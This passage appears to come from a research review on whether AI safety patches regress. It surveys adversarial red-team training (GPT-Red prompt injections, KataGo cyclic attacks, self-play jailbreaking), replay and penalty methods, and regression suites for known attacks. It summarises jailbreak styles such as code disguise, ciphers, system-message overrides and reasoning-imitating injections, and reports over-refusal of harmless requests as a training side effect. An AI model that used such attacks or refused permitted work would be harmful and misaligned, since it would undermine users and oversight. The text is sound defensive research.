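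That table shows hardly any regression. As long as the defender searched a little before each move, it could usually beat both the attacker it had just trained on and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to KataGo's training on a window of recent games, which was long enough to include games from every earlier round. The defender was therefore still training against old attacks, so the result doesn't show how long a defence lasts once a developer drops them from training.

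New attackers still beat the final defender. The ninth attacker won 42% of its games even when the defender used 65,536 search steps per move. Another, which the researchers trained separately with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, won 81% at 512 steps. Both used a cyclic attack, with stone arrangements that differ from earlier versions in ways that look minor to a human player. The old attackers still lose in the cross-play table, so these are new variants, though someone watching the games would probably conclude that the old attack had come back after nine patches.

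KataGo's official version shows the same gap between static and adaptive re-tests. After its developer added examples of the cyclic attack to the training games, the program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the patched program, and its win rate rose to 92%.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the fullest table for language models in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They applied PSRO, which trains against a mix of stored opponents, to chat models with 3 billion parameters. Each contest was a three-turn conversation. The first attack came from a fixed set of human-written prompts, and the attacker model wrote the other two.

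Over 15 rounds, the success rate of the fixed prompts fell from 52% to 1%. The initial attacker succeeded about 40% of the time against the untrained defender and almost never against the final defender. The duality gap, which is zero at equilibrium, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8.

So the last defender was tested against the first attacks and blocked them. But each row and column in this table represents its own mix of models, and a developer who releases a single model from a mix may not get the same protection. The initial attacker was also fairly weak. The last attacker succeeded 70% of the time against the same untrained defender.

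Ma and colleagues also infer that their game contains many cycles, because the spread of scores grew during the early rounds and shrank later, a shape that game theorists call a spinning top. This evidence is indirect, since scores also spread out when some models are stronger than others and there are no cycles. Counting the cycles, as the Core War experiment did, would have been more convincing.

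### Restarting from the original model

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, expected forgetting and designed their training to limit it. In each round they trained the original defender again instead of continuing from the latest version.

The researchers had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. An attacker model based on DeepSeek-R1 used these strategies to write jailbreaks for 4,000 harmful requests. It revised the ones that failed, and the researchers trained it on the ones that worked. They then trained the defender model to refuse the successful jailbreaks, mixing in 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. They ran two rounds of attack and defence.

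Restarting each defender from the original model stops damage from building up over successive updates. It also discards what the previous defender learned, so an old defence survives only if the old attacks are still in the training data. Wang and colleagues' algorithm adds successful jailbreaks to a store and has no step that empties it, so the second defender presumably trained on attacks from both rounds.

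They tested each defender on six kinds of attack that were known from the start. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Defender | Code | Persuasion | Past tense | Cipher | Collected jailbreaks | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| After round 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| After round 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

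The code attack, which disguises a harmful request as a programming task, went from succeeding most of the time to never succeeding. The cipher attack is the only one whose success rate ever rises from one row to the next, going from 0% to 0.5% and then back to 0%. The rates change in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 prompts per attack. If so, the rise came from a single prompt, which is too little to call a regression.

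The most important results for the evolving attacker are incomplete. The researchers tested it on 100 requests it had not trained on and counted an attack on a request as successful if at least one of eight attempts worked.

| | Original attacker | Round 1 attacker | Round 2 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original defender | 55 | 73 | – |
| Round 1 defender | – | 4 | 9 |
| Round 2 defender | – | – | 7 |

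Wang and colleagues report results for the round 2 defender against only the newest attacker. To show whether the second round of training weakened the first round's defence, they would also have had to run the round 1 attacker against that defender. Their main result, a fall in the attack success rate from 73% to 7%, compares different attackers as well as different defenders. Within the second round, training lowered the rate only from 9% to 7%, a difference of two requests.

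Some evidence suggests that the training also helped against attacks it did not include. Simple Adaptive Attack, a published method that adjusts its prompt to the model, was not in the training data. Its success rate was 100% against the original defender, 96% after one round of training and 38% after two. Those figures come from a fixed scoring rule. When a language model judged the answers instead, the original defender already blocked most of the attacks, so the true improvement may be smaller.

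### GPT-Red and successive OpenAI models

OpenAI has run the contest on a far larger scale. It trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it spends on reinforcement learning for a main GPT-5 model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red can alter one thing that the defender reads, such as a search result or an email, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward when a valid attack works, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

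In a smaller test of the method, the attack success rate repeatedly rose and then fell. It fell when the defender learned to resist one strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Early on, the attacker bluntly tried to override the system message. Later it wrote text that imitated the defender's reasoning, which the defender treated as its own.

A curve like this can't show whether old strategies return, because each point compares the current attacker with the current defender. A rise after a dip may come from a new strategy or from an old one that has started working again. Wallace and colleagues read the attacks and attribute the rises to new approaches. Saving the attacks from before each dip and running them on the later defenders would show whether the old strategies work again.

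In one experiment, saved versions of the attacker faced earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better than early ones against nearly all of the defenders. This shows that the attacker kept its ability to beat old defenders, but not whether the defender kept its ability to stop old attacks, which is the question about regressions. The early attackers did poorly, which could mean that the defences lasted or just that those attackers were weak.

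The researchers then replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on OpenAI models that had not been part of it, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Running one set of attacks on successive versions fills in a column of a cross-play table, and in this column later models tended to be safer. But Wallace and colleagues report only the overall comparison, so some individual attacks could have worked better on later models. The replay also doesn't test whether an old patch lasted, because the attacks were newer than the models.

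The result for GPT-5.6 is more useful on that point. OpenAI tested the model on a stored collection of prompt injections that people had written for a 2025 competition, and it resisted all of them; the one attack recorded as successful had been misgraded. GPT-5.6 therefore did not regress on any of these attacks, however earlier models performed.

This re-test reused existing attacks, and new ones did slightly better. When GPT-Red generated new injections for the same competition scenarios, fewer than 4% worked on GPT-5.6, and the rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. In chat-based tests, resistance to attacks that imitate the model's reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's resistance was lowest, from just over 50% to 89%, on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training. These included the stronger half of one batch of GPT-Red's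 attacks.

OpenAI has trained every main model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors. Each model trained against a stronger attacker than the one before, so the steady improvement doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI patched only the latest attack each time.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker tries a reasonable variety of attacks. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness. In a run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

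Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the same narrowing in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. An attacker that trained against an unchanging defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender kept learning too, no tactic made up more than 30%. In an example from Ma and colleagues, about 55% of the attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23% about killing.

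A defender trained against a repetitive attacker practises resisting only one kind of attack. It can score very well against that attacker while its older defences weaken, and testing it against similar attackers won't reveal the regression. Ma and colleagues found a related problem, overfitting, when they swapped opponents. A defender trained against one fixed attacker had an average harmfulness score of −9.65 against that attacker, where anything above zero is harmful. Against an attacker from their own population method, the same defender scored +7.43.

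### A guarantee that holds at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it trickier, and the defender answers it. A second model judges the result, and reinforcement learning trains the first model in both roles at once.

They prove that if the game reaches equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. In the proof, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a bare refusal. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to −1, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. But the defender could then score at least 0 by refusing everything. Since it would gain by switching, the game could not have been at equilibrium.

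A defender at equilibrium couldn't have any regressions, since no old attack would work on it. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee training will reach equilibrium. Versions trained before that point could still lose an old defence, and those are the versions a developer would be able to release.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. When answers vary, the proof's guarantee covers only the average score on each prompt. If helpful safe answers score above zero, a defender could answer some prompt unsafely one time in ten and still have a positive average score on it.

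A defender that refused everything would satisfy the theorem too, so the training also rewards it for answering harmless requests. Even with this reward, Llama 3.1 8B trained without a private reasoning step answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, down from 98.4% before training. With the reasoning step and some extra training on ordinary answers, it answered 93.6%.

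The measured safety gains are substantial but incomplete. For Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate on a fixed set of jailbreaks fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for a version trained on fixed attacks. The success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. For an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, the rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

These tests compare each model before and after training, so they could reveal a drop in average safety. On one set of plain harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses slightly less often after self-play (95.8%) than before it (97.1%), though the difference may be chance. None of the tests uses the attacks that the model itself wrote early in training, which would be the most direct way to detect forgetting during self-play.

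### Experiments that measured averages or the newest attack

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) ran four rounds of attack and defence on a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In each round, an attacker model wrote prompts similar to its earlier successes. The researchers then trained the current defender on that round's prompts, paired with the defender's own safest and most helpful answers. They didn't include attack prompts from earlier rounds.

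On a fixed set of 752 harmful prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% before the first round to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and finally 4.8%. A second fixed set showed a similar decline. The last defender answered about 36 of the 752 prompts unsafely, so at most about 36 can be regressions. An automated judge produced these figures. Human annotators found a smaller decline, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

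The results on the fixed sets limit how much general safety the model can have lost, but those sets didn't include the attacks patched in earlier rounds. For those attacks, Ge and colleagues report one figure per round: 29.7%, 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2%. Each figure comes from a new batch of prompts and a new defender, so the series doesn't track any attack over time and can't show whether the fourth defender had become vulnerable to the first batch again.

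Microsoft developed its Phi-3 models in a similar loop, which Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) call a "break-fix" cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. They collected training data, trained the model on preferred and rejected answers, measured its safety, had a team attack it, and used the weaknesses found to start the next round. They conclude that the cycle significantly reduced harmful output in a range of scenarios. Harmful output could have fallen overall even if some old attacks became easier.

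### Which designs could have caught a regression

The experiments differ most in what the last defender had to face.

| Experiment | Tests of the last defender | Result for old attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Messages from every round | Slight losses, within chance |
| Tseng and colleagues | Every earlier attacker | Resisted nearly all |
| Ma and colleagues | Attackers from every round | Resisted the first attacker |
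| Wang and colleagues | Six known attacks, newest attacker | Resisted the known attacks |
| Wallace and colleagues | Stored human attacks, new attacks | Resisted the stored attacks |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed benchmarks, outside attack methods | Its own early attacks untested |
| Ge and colleagues | Fixed test sets, newest attacks | Earlier rounds' attacks untested |

Only Dinan and colleagues' table shows individual regressions, and those are for an intermediate detector, not the last one. Even a complete table of averages would not have shown these regressions if the workers had tested their messages on every earlier version before submitting them.

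The three experiments with full tables all kept old attacks in training. Dinan and colleagues retrained on every past round, KataGo's training window included games from the beginning, and Ma and colleagues trained defenders against stored attackers. Their results are good evidence that defences can last when developers keep training on old attacks. MART comes closest to the riskier habit of patching the newest attack and moving on, but it lacks the regression test. Ge and colleagues could have run it by giving their first batch of prompts to their last model.

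## Replay, restarts and penalties that preserve old defences

The multi-round experiments with full cross-play tables all used some form of replay, which means mixing old attacks into later rounds of training. A developer can also retrain from a fixed starting model, penalise the new model for departing from the old one, or leave the model's weights unchanged and attach each patch separately. Replay has the best evidence, but none of these methods rules out regressions.

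### The replay objective

Replay adds two terms to the loss on the new attack:

total loss = L(new attack) + λ L(stored attacks) + μ L(harmless requests)

Each L is the average loss on one kind of example. The desired output is a refusal for both kinds of attack and a helpful answer for harmless requests. Without the last term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. The weights λ and μ set how much the old attacks and the harmless requests count.

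In the earlier toy model, training on attack B alone raised the refusal rate for B to 98% but cut the rate for the older attack A from 95% to 50%. Suppose the developer instead replays A with λ = 1 while training on B, leaving out harmless requests for simplicity. The first steps hardly change, because the model still refuses A and the loss on A is small. As the refusal rate for A falls to about 88%, its gradient grows until the two attacks' effects on the formality weight cancel out. Further training raises only the harmfulness weight, and the model ends up refusing both attacks 98% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the model refuses A only 79% of the time when it reaches 98% on B.

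The developer also has to decide what to store. The simplest record is the text of an attack with a refusal. A fuller one adds the old model's logits, the raw scores it gave every possible next token, which show how strongly it favoured each word of the refusal. Logits take far more space than text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 100-token refusal has 3.2 million scores, which take up about 6 megabytes at two bytes each. A successor with a different vocabulary can't use them directly.

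Drawing stored texts for replay at random favours attacks with many near-copies in the store, while drawing equally from each family of attacks protects the rare ones. The share of replayed examples has to grow with the number of families. If 5% of 10,000 training examples are old attacks and the store holds 50 families, each family gets only ten examples.

Finally, the developer can replay the exact attack texts or generate new examples of each attack family. Exact texts take little effort to reuse and are known to have worked, but the model may learn their wording instead of the method behind them. Generated examples cover more wordings, but they may differ too much from the original attack or never have worked at all. Replaying the originals as well guards against both problems.

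### Replay during user fine-tuning

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compares replay with other ways of preventing forgetting. The researchers studied services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained it on maths problems, film reviews or programming tasks. The methods that used stored safety prompts were limited to 250 to 500 of them, equal to 5% of the new data.

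The table gives the attack success rate after each kind of training, in per cent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | What it adds | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Refresh learning | Stored prompts and brief unlearning steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | Stored prompts with the old model's logits | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
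| A-GEM | A gradient check using stored prompts | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | A penalty on changed activations | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| MagMax | Merging of weights after training | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | A penalty on changes to important weights | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

The three methods with stored prompts had the lowest rates on every task, although A-GEM only tied with EWC on reviews. A-GEM uses the stored prompts only to compute a gradient. If the new gradient conflicts with that one, A-GEM removes the conflicting part from the new gradient. In the toy model, this would keep the refusal rate for A at 95% while the rate for B rose to 98%.

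Alssum and colleagues prefer DER overall because refresh learning cut accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%, while DER kept it at 94.4%. But DER reduced the share of maths problems solved from 24.8% to 22.0%.

In a harder test, 10% of the customer's examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning gave attack success rates of at least 76.7%. DER kept them between 1.7% and 5.9%, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for SafeInstr, an existing method that mixes safety examples into the new data without logits. A-GEM did worse, at 6.8% to 16.6%. LwF, which stores no prompts, did about as well as DER at the 10% share, but when the harmful share of the maths data rose to 20%, its rate rose to 55.6%, against 3.5% for DER.

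DER needed only a small store of prompts. When 10% of the examples in the maths data were harmful, cutting the store from 250 prompts to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

Replay increased over-refusal. After training on the partly harmful data, the DER models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with at most 3.0% for LwF. DER stored only harmful requests paired with refusals. Storing some harmless lookalikes as well might have reduced the problem, but the study did not test this.

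The results apply only partly to safety patches. In these experiments, the old behaviour was refusing plain harmful requests, and the new training taught unrelated skills or harmful compliance. A patch usually teaches more refusals, which should conflict less with the old ones. But a developer also has to preserve resistance to many different jailbreaks, and 50 prompts that reinforce refusals of plain harmful requests might not be enough.

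### Replaying the attacks that still work

A developer can save computation by replaying only attacks that the current model fails to refuse. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, did this with a store of about 200 jailbreaks. Each entry holds a jailbreak template, a harmful request, the full prompt and a record of how the program has changed it.

In each round, the program draws a batch of these prompts and measures the model's loss on a standard refusal. A high loss means the model is unlikely to refuse. The program discards prompts with a loss below 0.5 and makes altered copies of the rest. It then trains the model to refuse both the remaining prompts and the copies, and adds the effective copies to the store. A separate term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

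On a collection of about 70,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 4.4% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 16.4% to 12.2% for Llama 3 8B. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests. The test may overstate the method's benefit, because it used the same short list of harmful requests and many of the same families of jailbreak as the training.

Wang and colleagues also compared the changing store with a fixed one. All three attacks they tested succeeded less often with the changing store, whether the stores started with one, two or three types of jailbreak. Even the most varied fixed store did worse. This is good evidence that stored texts become less useful as the model learns them.

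However, discarding attacks that the model already refuses puts old defences at risk. If later training weakens one of those defences, the attack it blocked may no longer be in the store. A developer could avoid this by moving such attacks to an archive, testing them after each round and putting any that work again back into the training data.

### Restarting from a fixed model

With replay, a developer can either continue training the latest model or restart from a fixed earlier one and train it on all the data so far. Restarting prevents damage from building up over successive updates, which is why the lifelong-alignment experiment used it. Restarting also makes a bad patch easy to remove, since the developer can delete the patch's examples and retrain.

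The amount of training grows quickly when a developer restarts for every patch. If each patch adds 1,000 examples, a developer who restarts each time with all the examples so far trains on 210,000 in total over 20 patches. One who continues from the latest model and replays one old example for each new one trains on about 40,000.

A restart also preserves only what the data contains, as Meta found with its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's preferences to score answers. In the early rounds, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained the next version on the best ones. Each version started from the base model again, but Meta trained the third only on answers from the second. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier versions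 at writing rhyming lines.

Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. It had noticed the loss of rhyming by reading outputs, not by measuring it. Rhyming is a writing skill, but a developer who restarts with only the newest attacks could lose an old defence in the same way.

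Neither Meta nor the lifelong-alignment researchers compared restarting with continuing on the same data, so it is unclear how many regressions a restart prevents beyond those that replay prevents. The malware experiments showed that even training on all the old data doesn't prevent every regression.

### Penalties for losing old resistance

Replay teaches the new model the right response to old attacks. A penalty can also hold it close to the old model's outputs in the cases that the old model handled correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* applies this idea to image classifiers. The developer has an old model o and a more robust replacement s, and trains a copy of s, called f, with this loss:

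loss = γ L(f(x′), y) + α D(f(x′), s(x′)) + β c D(f(x′), o(x′))

x′ is an attacked image and y is its correct label. L is the usual classification loss, and D is half the squared distance between two models' logits. The factor c is 1 if the old model labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. The β term therefore pulls f towards the old model only where the old model resisted the attack, while the α term keeps f close to the stronger replacement everywhere. The three weights add up to 1. At each step, an attack program searches for the alteration to the image that maximises the loss, and the training step then reduces that loss.

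The paper measures success by robustness negative flips. An image counts as one if the attack program finds no alteration within a set limit that fools the old model but finds one that fools the new model. The program attacks each model from scratch, so this is an adaptive re-test, and the two models may face different alterations of the same image.

The researchers took seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks. Replacing one classifier with a more robust one produced robustness negative flips on roughly 2% to 6% of test images. They then tried three training methods on the ten replacements with the most flips. The table gives average flips as a percentage of all test images.

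| Method | Flips on ordinary images | Flips under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Positive-congruent training | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| Positive-congruent training on attacked images | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Robustness-congruent training | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Robustness-congruent training was the only method that reduced flips under attack, but by just 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 test images. It increased flips in three of the ten replacements. The flip rate also understates the problem because it is a share of all test images, including those on which the old models already failed. The old models resisted attack on about 58% of the images, and about one in twelve of those became vulnerable after plain replacement.

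Positive-congruent training, an earlier method that applies the same kind of penalty to unaltered images, cut flips on those images by more than half but more than tripled them under attack. A developer who checks only that answers on unaltered images stay the same could therefore miss a serious loss of resistance to attack.

The paper also proves that adding such a constraint doesn't slow learning in general. As the number of training examples n grows, the trained model approaches the best model that satisfies the constraint, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would without the constraint. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any model in the chosen family can avoid flips altogether.

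### Compatibility penalties for language models

Researchers have used similar penalties on language models, but only to preserve the quality of ordinary answers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer replaces the base model under a product. The developer then has to retrain the product's adapter, a small set of added weights trained for one task. MUSCLE trains the new adapter a second time. Where the adapted model predicts the next token correctly, the loss pulls it towards the probabilities the new model gave after the first training, and where it predicts wrongly, towards the old model's probabilities.

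On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, 10.3% of all questions were negative flips when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. MUSCLE reduced this to 6.1%. It also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the drop in negative flips probably came from a better model rather than closer agreement with the old one. When Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, a much larger upgrade, negative flips rose slightly with MUSCLE, from 3.1% to 3.3%.

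Echterhoff and colleagues also tried having the new model follow the old one wherever the old one had been right, which is closer to the rule in robustness-congruent training. On a test of practical reasoning, this cut negative flips by 20%, compared with 34% for their own rule. The method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so it would not work for a change from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

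*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers. The penalty applies only when the model in training does worse than the model it started from. In reinforcement learning, this happens when a reward model scores its answer lower than the starting model's. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, it happens when the preferred answer has become less likely. The loss then raises the probability of the better answer.

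A negative flip is a case where a judge prefers the starting model's answer to the new model's. On a Chinese dataset about responsibility and safety, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, negative flips occurred in 53.6% of cases after DPO alone and 28.0% after DPO with FlipGuard. Applying FlipGuard's penalty to every example, instead of only those that got worse, gave 41.9%. With reinforcement learning, FlipGuard reduced negative flips by less, from 20.1% to 16.1%.

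A similar penalty for safety patches could apply whenever the new model became less likely than the old one to refuse a stored jailbreak. Neither Echterhoff and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested resistance to attacks, and the results for image classifiers show that preserving ordinary answers does not ensure that this resistance is preserved.

### Patches attached to the input

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) places 50 learned vectors in front of the user's text. The vectors work like a system prompt but need not correspond to any words. The developer trains them to make the model's answers resemble those of a safer model. Removing them restores the original model exactly.

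For Llama 2 7B, a patch increases the number of weights by 0.003%. It reduced a toxicity score by 69%. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, reduced the score by 73% but added about 200 times as many weights as the patch. The patch slowed the model's answers by 2.5%, while LoRA slowed them by 24%.

Arif and colleagues also tested directly whether one safety patch weakens another. They trained a patch against toxic language, then tried several ways of adding training against gender bias. They measured toxicity on 120 prompts chosen to provoke it.

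| Configuration | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| No patch | 100% |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% |
| Same patch trained further on bias, no replay | 58% |
| Same patch trained further on bias, with replay | 58% |
| Toxicity patch frozen, bias patch added, with replay | 83% |
| Average of two separate patches | 100% |

Every way of adding the bias patch undid some of the protection against toxic language, and averaging the two patches removed all of it. Replay didn't lower the toxic rate, even though half of the later training examples came from the toxicity data. It did halve the perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is) of answers to the toxicity prompts, and it further reduced gender bias. A patch of fifty vectors may have too little capacity for both tasks, but the study did not repeat the test with a longer one.

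Freezing the toxicity patch didn't preserve its effect either. The model processes both patches together, so the new vectors can change how it responds to the old ones. An old patch may therefore stop working even if its own vectors stay the same. The experiment measured toxic language, not resistance to jailbreaks, and used only one model and one order of training.

### Successive edits to the weights

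Model editing instead changes a few chosen weights directly, usually to correct a single fact. This makes it attractive for quick repairs, but later edits can erase earlier ones. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. They inserted invented facts one at a time, in samples of 1,000, never editing the same subject twice.

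ROME edits a model by changing one layer. At first, almost every new edit worked, while the model slowly forgot earlier ones. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly lost nearly all its edits, along with its ability to do ordinary language tasks. Gupta and colleagues traced the collapse to single "disabling edits", which moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer caused no sudden collapse, but the model forgot earlier edits much faster and kept only a handful at any time.

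A developer who tested only the newest edit would have seen a success rate near 100% throughout the gradual phase. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a better check, comparing the earliest quarter of the edits with the latest quarter after a long series of edits to Qwen3-VL 4B, a model that reads text and images. For fine-tuning and DPO, the latest edits scored considerably higher, which indicates forgetting. For WISE, an editing method designed for long series of edits, both groups scored about equally low, so interference among all the edits was the more likely cause.

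These studies edited facts, each with its own answer, so patches that all teach refusals may interfere with each other less than these edits did. The comparison of early and late edits would work equally well for patches if the developer also recorded how well each patch worked when it was new.

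## Regression suites for known attacks

When programmers fix a bug, they often add a regression test, a short program that fails if the bug comes back. The tests accumulate into a suite, and each new version has to pass all of them before release. A developer can build a similar suite from known attacks on a language model, but the results are much harder to interpret because the model's answers vary randomly and the judges that score them are unreliable.

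### Software flaws that came back

In October 2020, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, accidentally removed an old security fix. *regreSSHion* (2024), an advisory from the security firm Qualys, traces the flaw back to 2006, when a researcher first reported it. Version 4.4p1 fixed the flaw, but it returned in version 8.5p1, and until version 9.8p1 an attacker without a password could take full control of some Linux servers.

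Miller (2025), the maintainer responsible, explains in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* that he lost two lines from a change of about 500 lines while merging it by hand. Other programmers review nearly all significant changes to OpenSSH, but nobody reviews the merge again.

OpenSSH's *Call for testing* explains that anyone can run the included regression tests with one command, but a short test could easily have missed this flaw. Qualys needed about 10,000 tries on average to trigger it. If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a test with 100 tries would detect the flaw about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of detection would require about 30,000 tries. A check that the two lines were still in the code would have found the problem immediately.

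In 2019, Apple reintroduced a flaw in the iPhone's operating system that it had already fixed. Williamson (2019) reported the flaw in March, Apple patched it in iOS 12.3 in May, and Williamson published the full details in July. The flaw returned in iOS 12.4, and Apple patched it again in August. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 12.4.1* (2019), the notice for the second patch, lists the flaw under its original identifier but gives no indication that Apple had fixed it before, so anyone who read only the notice would have thought this was the first fix.

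A second iPhone flaw came back because of a later fix. According to Azad (2020), two parts of the system could each release the same piece of memory, which attackers could exploit. Apple's patch in iOS 12 blocked the attack without removing its cause. It never released the memory in the risky cases, so the system gradually wasted memory. In iOS 13, Apple fixed the waste by releasing the memory again, which restored the original flaw.

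Azad first suspected a variant of the old flaw, because the public test program for that flaw ran for a minute without crashing the phone. The program did crash the phone when left to run longer, and it worked within seconds once one technique was replaced. Azad concludes that Apple had not run effective regression tests for at least these two well-known flaws.

Developers can undo a fix without noticing for years. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016, and that attackers were exploiting by 2022. In another report, Stone (2022) counted 18 "zero-days" in the first half of 2022, meaning flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Stone estimates that more thorough patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. A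 regression suite that contains only the original form of each attack would miss many variants.

### Why models are harder to re-test

The lost fixes in OpenSSH and iOS were visible in the source code, so a careful reader could have found them by comparing versions. A developer can compare two system prompts or two filter thresholds the same way, but not two sets of weights, because retraining can change billions of numbers at once and no single one of them blocks a particular attack. To check whether a retrained model still resists an old attack, the developer has to run the attack and look at the answers.

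A model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Angell and colleagues gave each of their jailbreak prompts to a model ten times and had a judge score every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). For most prompts, all ten answers got the same score. But for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter, the gap was at least 0.75. If a regression suite tried such a prompt only once per model version, the result could look like a regression, a repair or no change.

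The judge can also be wrong. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. A new model that replaces refusals with harmless, evasive answers would then seem to have lost its defences. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) checked an automated judge against human labels. The judge rated 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and 37.9% of safe ones as harmful.

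Errors on that scale can hide a real change. The judge would report

measured success rate = 37.9% + 0.457 × true success rate

where 0.457 is what remains of 1 after subtracting both error rates. If the true rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the measured rate would rise only from 40.2% to 42.5%.

However, the judge must have raised false alarms less often in the benchmark itself. It rated 18.65% of the responses to jailbreaks as unsafe, but the error rates above would have produced a figure of at least 37.9%. The human-labelled responses came from a different, smaller set of requests and may have been harder to judge. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's errors on the suite's own attacks, and check them again if a new model writes in a different style.

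Updates also often change individual answers, even when nobody is attacking. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) studied this in 2023 by having five versions of GPT-3.5 label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The study tried four prompts on two collections of comments and treated every pair of versions as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons. The newer version was less accurate in 58.8% of them. Overall, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong, and even updates that improved accuracy almost always got at least one previously correct label wrong.

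In the collection of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the total but 90% of the regressions. The newer versions mostly failed by letting toxic text through, which is the more serious error for a safety filter. These models are now obsolete, and the study did not test attacks.

### What to store

A suite entry starts with the exact text of the attack, the harmful request inside it and the answer it produced. For a prompt injection, the developer also needs the web page or email that carried the attack, the user's task and the tools the agent could use.

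The entry also has to record the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, any retrieved documents, and the temperature. Park and colleagues found that a different system prompt can change an attack's success rate, so re-testing a new model under a different prompt can't show whether the model or the prompt caused the result.

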